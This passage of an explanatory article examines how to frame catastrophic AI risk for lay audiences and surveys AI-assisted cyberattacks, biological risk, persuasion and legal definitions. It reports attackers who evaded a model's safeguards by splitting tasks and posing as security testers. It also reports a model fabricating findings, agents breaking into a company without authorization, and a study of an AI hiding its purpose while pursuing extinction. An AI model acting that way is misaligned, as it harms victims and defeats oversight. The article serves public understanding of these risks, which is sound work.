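# How to frame catastrophic AI risk for non-specialist audiences

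## What is a catastrophic AI risk, and what does it mean to frame one?

A catastrophic AI risk is a risk that artificial intelligence will contribute to harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover from it. Examples include a pandemic that terrorists start with a virus an AI system helped them design, a cyberattack that leaves a country without power for weeks, a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, and human extinction. Researchers, company executives, campaigners and politicians warn the public about these harms, but they disagree about which to put first. Some lead with extinction and others with disasters that most people would survive. Still others think it is a mistake to talk about future disasters while AI already does harm through biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

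The choice of frame affects what listeners understand and what they later support. It also affects how honest the message is, because the harms differ in likelihood and in the strength of the evidence for them.

### Catastrophic, existential and extinction risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by scope (one person, a region or group, or all of humanity) and by intensity. A danger is endurable if the victims can recover or live with the damage, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. A stolen car, for example, is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that intelligent life that began on Earth would either die out or permanently lose most of its potential.

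In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) listed four classes of existential risk, only one of which is extinction. Humanity might also survive but never reach full technological development, or reach it in a form that is dismal and beyond repair, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them. A permanent world dictatorship would therefore count even if it kept all its subjects alive. The main criterion is permanence. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover, whereas he listed a stable, repressive world government as an existential risk.

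Extinction risk, the risk that every human dies, is a kind of existential risk, which is itself a kind of catastrophic risk. Mass death or damage from which humanity could recover is catastrophic but not existential.

In ordinary English, though, an existential threat is a threat to the existence of something, such as an invading army for a small country or a streaming service for a chain of cinemas. A listener who hears that AI poses an existential risk will probably take this to mean that AI might kill everyone, or just that the risk is very serious. Bostrom meant neither, and few listeners would guess that his term covers a dictatorship that executes no one. People polled about "existential risk" may therefore be answering a different question from people polled about "human extinction".

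The definition also has critics who think it leaves out too much. *Calamity Theory*, a book about existential risk, argues in its opening chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, that Bostrom's bar is needlessly high and puts planetary-scale violence and mass suffering in a lesser category. Bostrom did write that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor, but the ranking is deliberate and rests on a particular view of what makes extinction bad. He takes that view from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see the bigger gap between peace and the 99 percent war. He himself saw a much bigger gap between the two wars, since the surviving one percent could rebuild, and the Earth might stay habitable for another billion years. Anyone who shares Parfit's judgement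 has a reason to treat extinction as a harm of a different order, but someone who mainly minds the deaths of people now alive has much less reason to. If Parfit was right about most people, most of the audience for a public warning is in that second group.

### How bad, who causes it, and when

Public argument about AI tends to run together the size of a harm, its cause and its date.

The main division by cause is between misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, and loss of control, where AI systems do harm by acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Either can lead to harm of any size.

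| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A terrorist uses AI to design and release a virus that kills everyone | A system far more capable than any human pursues a badly chosen goal and kills everyone in the process |
| Existential, with survivors | A small group uses obedient AI to set up a world dictatorship that nobody can ever remove | AI systems take over for good and keep humans alive without any say in their future |
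| Large-scale, but humanity recovers | Criminals use AI to shut down a country's hospitals and power grid | An AI agent escapes its developer and does similar damage before engineers stop it |

The risks in the left-hand column would remain even if engineers solved the problem in the right-hand one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Better control makes such a system more dependable for its owner, so a perfectly obedient one that gave its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else would be exactly what someone trying to rule the world needs.

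The two columns do not cover every risk. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, named four sources of danger. Malicious use and "rogue AIs" match the two columns. The other two are competitive races, which push companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, and accidents inside the organizations that build AI. Many present harms also fit neither column. For example, a hiring program can reject qualified applicants because of a bias in its training data without anyone intending that result or losing control of the program.

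Timing is a separate matter, and the usual labels for it are misleading. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to calling bias and inequality "near term" and uncontrollable AI "long term". Bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and a failure of control could do serious damage within a decade. The labels also favor one side, since "long term" suggests farsightedness and "near term" can suggest shortsightedness. A given danger also isn't confined to one date. *Against racing to AGI* points out that governments might prevent catastrophic misuse for years and still suffer it later, after the technology or the people in charge had changed.

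An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would kill more than 800 million people, many times the toll of any war. Yet by Bostrom's definition it would not be existential in itself, because nine people in ten would be alive to rebuild. Humanity has recovered from worse, since Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll of the Black Death at 200 million, which they equate to four billion deaths today. The comparison is uncertain, though, because medieval villages did not depend on imported medicines or a power grid, and a modern society might break down in ways that a medieval one could not. If the breakdown were permanent, the pandemic would be existential. Bostrom lists "unrecovered collapse" among the possibilities, but holds that anyone who predicts it needs to explain why recovery would fail. Deciding whether such a pandemic is existential therefore requires a forecast of the decades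 after it as well as an estimate of the deaths.

The same pandemic could also have different causes. If a terrorist group designed the virus with an AI system's help, the pandemic is misuse. If an AI agent made and released the virus against its developer's wishes, it is loss of control. If the virus leaked from a careless laboratory, it is neither. The harm to victims would be the same, but legislators should distinguish between these causes because restricting access to dangerous models does little about an agent that disobeys its own developer.

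### Where legislators draw the line

Lawyers need a definition they can apply without forecasting the next century, and American state legislators have used numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law as enacted, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack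 or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the term "critical harm" and a different threshold from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and an overhaul of it on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's account of the changes, describes how the new version adopted California's term and threshold. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), repeats California's definition almost word for word and will take effect on January 1, 2027.

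| Law | Term | Dead or seriously injured | Damage | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Critical harm | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Repealed |
| New York RAISE Act, March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

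New York thus adopted a stronger term while lowering its threshold. California's threshold changed too, since an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis of its bill put it at more than 100 deaths. Neither figure marks a natural boundary between catastrophic harm and harm that is terrible but not catastrophic.

The legal definition of a catastrophic AI risk is very different from the philosophical one. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. A similar attack with expert-level help from a frontier model would pass the statutory threshold on injuries alone, so the law can classify an attack on one city's subway as catastrophic.

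A permanent world dictatorship set up without bloodshed would not count, because no single incident would cause enough death, injury or destruction. Both statutes also exclude lawful activity of the federal government. On a plain reading, even a devastating cyberattack falls outside the definition if a human hacker closely directs the model throughout, because the cyberattack clause applies only where meaningful human oversight is missing.

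The definition matters for public communication as well as for compliance. Both laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that tells the public it manages catastrophic risk may be using the term in this narrow legal sense, while its audience imagines something far larger.

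### What a frame is

A frame is the choice of which part of an issue a message emphasizes, and so which causes and remedies it suggests. Researchers use the word in two rather different senses.

Equivalence framing changes the words but keeps the facts fixed. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the classic demonstration. Participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 Americans and chose between two programs. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78 percent chose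 the gamble. The programs were the same in both versions, because 400 people die if 200 of 600 live, and the gamble saves 200 on average in both.

The same odds can be described as "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone" or "a 90 percent chance that it does not". Some wording choices in public warnings are like this, but most of the dispute is about emphasis framing, in which the messages present different facts.

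*Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm* (Entman, 1993) describes framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A warning about AI-assisted bioterrorism draws attention to malicious users and restrictions on access. A warning about systems that escape control draws attention to the developers, and perhaps to halting development. A story about a biased hiring program draws attention to audits and discrimination law. All of these can be accurate and still leave audiences with different ideas of what "the AI problem" is.

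In *Framing Theory* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman explained how emphasis can change an opinion without changing the beliefs behind it. They treated an attitude as a weighted sum, Σ vᵢwᵢ, where vᵢ is a person's rating of something on one consideration and wᵢ is the weight that consideration gets. For example, someone might rate a licensing law for AI developers at +2 for preventing disasters and −1 for slowing useful products. With equal weights of 0.5, the attitude comes to +0.5. If a message raises the weight on disasters to 0.8, and so lowers the other to 0.2, the attitude rises to +1.4, although the person's two ratings have not changed. Chong and Druckman cited an experiment in which 85 percent of respondents favored allowing a hate group to hold a rally when the question began with the importance of free speech, compared with 45 percent when it began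 with the risk of violence.

Experiments that vary emphasis are harder to interpret than the disease problem. A message about extinction and a message about job loss differ in their facts, plausibility, vividness and the remedy they bring to mind, so if one wins more support, it is hard to tell which difference explains why. Choosing what to emphasize also raises a question of accuracy that pure rewording does not, because one message may rest on much better evidence than the other.

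In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Over 30,000 people signed it. According to Bristow and colleagues, other researchers objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to harm the industry was already doing. That objection is about emphasis, but Bristow and colleagues also trace much of the wider conflict to a factual disagreement over how likely AI is to ever escape human control, and changing the emphasis cannot resolve that disagreement.

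### What a frame can change

The best frame depends on the outcome it is judged by. One possible outcome is comprehension, meaning whether people can afterwards explain correctly what might happen, how it might happen, and how sure experts are. Another is perceived likelihood, or how probable people think the event is. A third is worry, which need not match perceived likelihood, since people can worry a lot about a disaster they think is improbable or very little about one they think is likely.

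Policy support is whether people favor a particular measure, such as a licensing law. Salience is how high AI ranks among the problems people think are important. It can stay low even when most people tell a pollster they are worried about AI, because saying so takes no effort and doesn't require them to weigh AI against other concerns, such as food prices. Action is what people do, such as writing to a representative, giving money, or changing their vote. Surveys usually record only what people say they would do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did.

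A message can succeed on one of these outcomes and fail on another. A frightening film might worry viewers but leave them badly mistaken about how AI could cause harm, while a careful explanation might correct that mistake without moving anyone to act. A message's effect on understanding therefore needs to be measured separately from its effect on worry and action.

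## How could people use AI to carry out cyberattacks or spread disease on a large scale?

A public warning about AI misuse is accurate only if AI makes attackers more capable. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. A model's knowledge is a poor guide to uplift because a large attack has several stages and fails if any one of them fails.

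Suppose a group has a 90 percent chance of getting through each of the first four stages of an attack and a 1 percent chance of getting through the fifth. Its chance of success is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.66 percent. An AI system that made the first four stages certain would raise that only to 1 percent, but one that raised the chance at the fifth stage to 10 percent would raise it to about 6.6 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters which stage stops most attackers. The calculation covers a single attack, and AI may also let one group try many targets at once.

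### The stages of a cyberattack

To do serious damage through a computer network, attackers have to map the target's systems, find a flaw that lets them in, steal passwords or other credentials, and use these to spread from machine to machine until they reach the systems that matter. Then they try to steal data or break something before anyone notices. Each stage can take skilled people hours or days, and the shortage of such people limits how many organizations a group can attack at once.

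AI has already loosened that limit in at least one real campaign. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected a spying operation in mid-September 2025 and described it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It labelled the group behind the operation GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

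The hackers used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, inside a framework that split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses. Once a human had entered a target, Claude scanned the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. Humans approved the break-in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

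That figure is a share of labor, which is different from uplift. GTG-1002 was a professional, well-funded group that could presumably have broken into some of these organizations without AI, though nobody knows how many. Its tools were mostly standard open-source security programs. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks on this scale, but the campaign is weak evidence for that because an experienced group ran it. The account also comes from one company, which could see only what the hackers did with its own product.

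California's SB 53 doesn't cover a cyberattack carried out with "meaningful human oversight," and lawyers could argue either way about whether an operator who spends five minutes approving four hours of work provides it.

### How far a model gets on its own

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how much of an attack a model can complete without human help. Its main test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

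No model had finished the test before April 2026, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview also solved AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes as simulating an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or a power plant.

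| Model | Reported | "The Last Ones" completed | Average steps out of 32 | "Cooling Tower" completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Never | 16 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given | Never |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models that finished. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 7 to 65 percent, and with six it is about 26 to 88 percent, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may be closer in ability than their scores are. There is clearer evidence of improvement over time. On a separate set of short hacking exercises, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded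 at 73 percent of them. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models then exceeded that trend.

The simulations leave out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. The model starts with access to the network and faces no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. However, AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at the cap. An attacker who paid for more tokens could expect to get further.

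Anthropic stopped GTG-1002 by closing the group's accounts, but a developer cannot do this when attackers run a model on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer cannot switch it off afterwards. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this trend does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jump in ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, safeguards on a company's own service will give defenders months of extra time rather than years.

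### What "Critical" means

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a top level for cybersecurity called Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

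OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) said that the company could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) classified Astra as Critical, the first of the company's models to be classified that way.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it escaped from a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

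Most of this evidence concerns the first condition, finding and exploiting flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, was more cautious about complete attacks. It found that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra was also barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, with a success rate of 52 percent compared with 51 percent. An attacker who wants to stay inside a power company's network for weeks needs that skill, and it seems to be improving more slowly than the others.

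"Critical" describes what a model can do with its usual restrictions relaxed, so it doesn't mean that any member of the public could use the model to do the same. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and trained the standard version to refuse. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can try many times, so OpenAI also relies on automated monitoring and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. The company also guards against a model acting without authorization, as its agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, though that was a loss of control rather than misuse.

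### From a break-in to a disaster

GTG-1002 stole information, which rarely kills anyone. A cyberattack becomes a catastrophe when it stops something people cannot do without, over a wide area, for longer than the backups last.

Electricity is the most serious case because so much else depends on it. Water utilities need power for their pumps, and hospitals can run on generators only while they have fuel. Attackers can also target these services directly. A hospital that loses its records and laboratory systems has to postpone operations and send ambulances elsewhere, which puts patients across the region at risk. An attack on a water system is dangerous if it cuts pressure or disrupts treatment. If payment systems failed, people would be unable to buy food and fuel. Corrupted bank records could be worse than missing ones because nobody would know which balances to trust.

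Past attacks give some idea of the scale. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. That is ten times the threshold for catastrophe in California's law. The attackers did it without modern AI, though the world recovered quickly from the damage.

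Several things limited the damage from these attacks, and AI weakens some of them more than others. Equipment and layout vary among power plants and waterworks, so an attack built for one site often fails at the next. Adapting it used to take specialists, but an AI agent that can study each site separately could make that work much cheaper. AI is less useful against manual controls, mechanical safety devices, offline backups and repair crews. The worst plausible cyberattack would therefore hit many sites at once and physically damage equipment that takes months to replace.

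Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several of them to search a test version of the institute's research platform. They found and fixed a previously unknown error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. But fixing an error often takes longer than finding it. A browser company can send an update to most of its users within days, but a small water utility may depend on old control equipment that it cannot easily shut down to update. Better models could therefore make browsers safer while leaving small water utilities more exposed, at least for some years.

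| Stage | What AI changes | What stays hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the target | Agents do it cheaply, on many networks at once | Little |
| Getting in | Agents find flaws and write the code to exploit them | Fully hardened targets |
| Spreading through the network | Agents can do most of the work | Avoiding alert defenders |
| Disrupting a physical service | Agents have succeeded in simulation | Equipment that differs by site, safety devices, manual control |
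| Keeping the service down | Little evidence so far | Backups and repair crews |

### The stages of a biological attack

A group that wants to cause an epidemic has to choose a disease, obtain or build the organism, grow enough of it, and release it, all without infecting its own members too early or attracting police attention. If the disease passes easily from person to person, the outbreak can keep growing after the attackers stop, whereas most cyberattacks shrink as engineers repair the damage.

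Language models could plausibly help with reading, planning and working out why an experiment failed. Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or tell by eye whether cells are healthy. If a lack of this knowledge is what stops most would-be attackers, a chatbot that answers every textbook question might not help them much.

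*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this question, a randomized trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to have access to either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. They received a list of goals and an inventory that included materials they did not need, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

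Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a virus that is common in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. The researchers had decided in advance to judge the trial by three of the tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

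The AI group did do better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a gap just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it, but the probability of some improvement was about 85 percent under their model.

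Some details suggest why the help was modest. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, and a novice would struggle to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the physical technique. During the trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped.

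### Why the trial settles less than it seems to

The trial could not have shown that AI doesn't help, even though the success rate was 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without, and a group of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. Because so few novices succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

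The experiment was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing. They did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project, and part of the DNA work was simpler than in real life. But they had only eight weeks, while a determined group could take years. They also had to stop studying when they left the building, and had nothing to gain beyond their pay and a completion bonus.

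Most importantly, the trial used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and developers have since released several stronger generations. As of October 2026, no comparable public trial had tested novices using 2026 models in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer systems make fewer of the mistakes with genetic sequences that held participants back. The trial is good evidence that the 2025 models did not turn ordinary students into virologists in two months, but it is weak evidence about later models.

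Other studies found larger effects, mostly at earlier stages of the work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet. It also found that the models were more useful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting experiments. These findings are compatible with the trial. A workable plan gets someone started, and the participants with AI did start more tasks and get further, but few people in either group finished.

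### Help for people who already have skills

Two kinds of AI matter here, chatbots and the specialized design tools that biologists use. These tools learn from biological data and propose new proteins or genetic sequences. They exist mainly to develop medicines, but RAND, an American research organization that works largely on security policy, warns that someone could use them to design a toxin or a more dangerous pathogen. Until recently, people needed considerable expertise to run them. An AI agent can now choose a tool, operate it and interpret its output, which may lower that barrier.

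The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, pointed out in July 2026 that a model can be dangerous in this way just by making existing abilities available to more people, even if it doesn't advance biology. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* tested agents on some of the computer work involved in assembling a virus's DNA, and compared them with PhD biologists who could also program. The agents equalled or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that required creativity. That is a clear change from the wrong sequences that Hong and colleagues' participants received in 2025, although testing an agent alone on a computer task is different from testing a novice who is trying to get help in a laboratory.

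Developers can leave dangerous data out of a design tool's training. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models and had little effect on abilities it wasn't meant to remove, but that further training might undo it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that no single safeguard will be enough against capable agents, and recommends several layers of protection, including filtered training data and models that refuse dangerous requests.

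AI companies have to judge these risks themselves before the evidence is complete. Anthropic has one threshold for AI help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it had not crossed CB-2.

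The trial doesn't contradict that judgement, because the two concern different people. Hong and colleagues studied beginners attempting established techniques, which is closer to the question behind CB-1. A well-resourced group would already have a laboratory and trained staff, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask it better questions. AI might therefore help a competent biologist more than an amateur, at least while laboratory skill remains the main obstacle. There are far fewer competent biologists than amateurs, but they have always been the more dangerous group.

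| Stage | What AI changes | What stays hard |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Non-experts can write workable plans | Telling good advice from bad |
| Genetic design on a computer | Agents match trained biologists on routine tasks | Tasks that need creativity |
| Laboratory work | Modest help for novices in 2025 | Manual skill and practice |
| Obtaining materials and a laboratory | Little public evidence | Money, suppliers' checks, secrecy |
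| Producing and releasing the organism | Little public evidence | Testing it, handling it safely, avoiding arrest |

A group might also cause a pandemic by accident. Even if it is deterred from using a virus as a weapon, the virus could still leak from its laboratory. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and specialists responded to the accidental release of a virus that someone had created with AI. In the scenario, several governments and other groups were also racing to acquire similar weapons. The exercises tested how institutions might respond, not how likely such an accident is.

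### Why mass death is easier than extinction

In 2025, RAND also examined whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarized it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They imagined an AI system that wanted to kill everyone, so the study was more about loss of control than misuse, but a human attacker would face the same physical obstacles.

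The nuclear scenario that Vermeer's team studied sets a rough upper limit on the harm a cyberattack could do. The team concluded that even if an attacker somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. An attack on power and water supplies would do far less harm.

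The team did find that disease could plausibly cause extinction, though with great difficulty. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some people would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening. An attacker who had killed billions with a disease that spreads by itself would still have to find the last few thousand people in isolated communities and infect them on purpose, after the transport and industry needed to reach them had collapsed.

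The third scenario involves industrial gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the weight of plastic humanity makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Whoever made them would need to run factories on an enormous scale without international monitors noticing.

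Vermeer's team listed four things an AI system would need to do to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get humans to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating once no people were left to maintain it. A human group that misused AI could supply the goal itself, and AI might help it with the second and third requirements. The fourth is a much greater problem, because the attackers would be dying or struggling to survive like everyone else when the hardest part of the work began. Unless the first attack killed everyone, they would need an AI system that could finish the job without them, and by then it would hardly matter whether the plan had started as misuse or as loss of control.

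The RAND study relied on reasoning, and three people cannot think of every scenario. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from an organization that warns about such dangers, argues that the obstacles matter only if the AI system needs to act quickly. Once humanity had permanently lost control, a system could take as long as it needed to find the remaining survivors, or make some people kill others. This is a serious objection to RAND's conclusion about AI in general, but a much weaker one to its conclusion about misuse, because it assumes that AI has already taken control from everyone, including the people who were using it.

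## How could people use AI to undermine a political system?

Besides aiding cyberattacks and the engineering of viruses, AI could help someone attack the institutions a society uses to choose and remove its rulers, such as elections, courts, newspapers, and officials who can refuse an unlawful order. An attacker might try to change voters' opinions, monitor and silence opponents, or seize power using machines in place of soldiers and civil servants. Researchers have measured AI's effect on opinions in large experiments. There is much less evidence about surveillance, and the argument about coups is mostly a forecast, although a coup could do by far the most harm.

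### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's side. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

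Model size mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would make a model about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The best tactic was to supply a lot of facts. Models told to do this were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

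Persuasive AI may therefore be within reach of small groups. The researchers had a small open-weight model generate several possible replies, and trained a second model to pick the one it predicted would change a person's mind the most. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system would not have run on a laptop.

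As the models became more persuasive, they also became less accurate. Fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the figure for the newer GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to argue with facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A campaign could therefore spread a lot of false information without intending to.

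### Elections and expert persuaders

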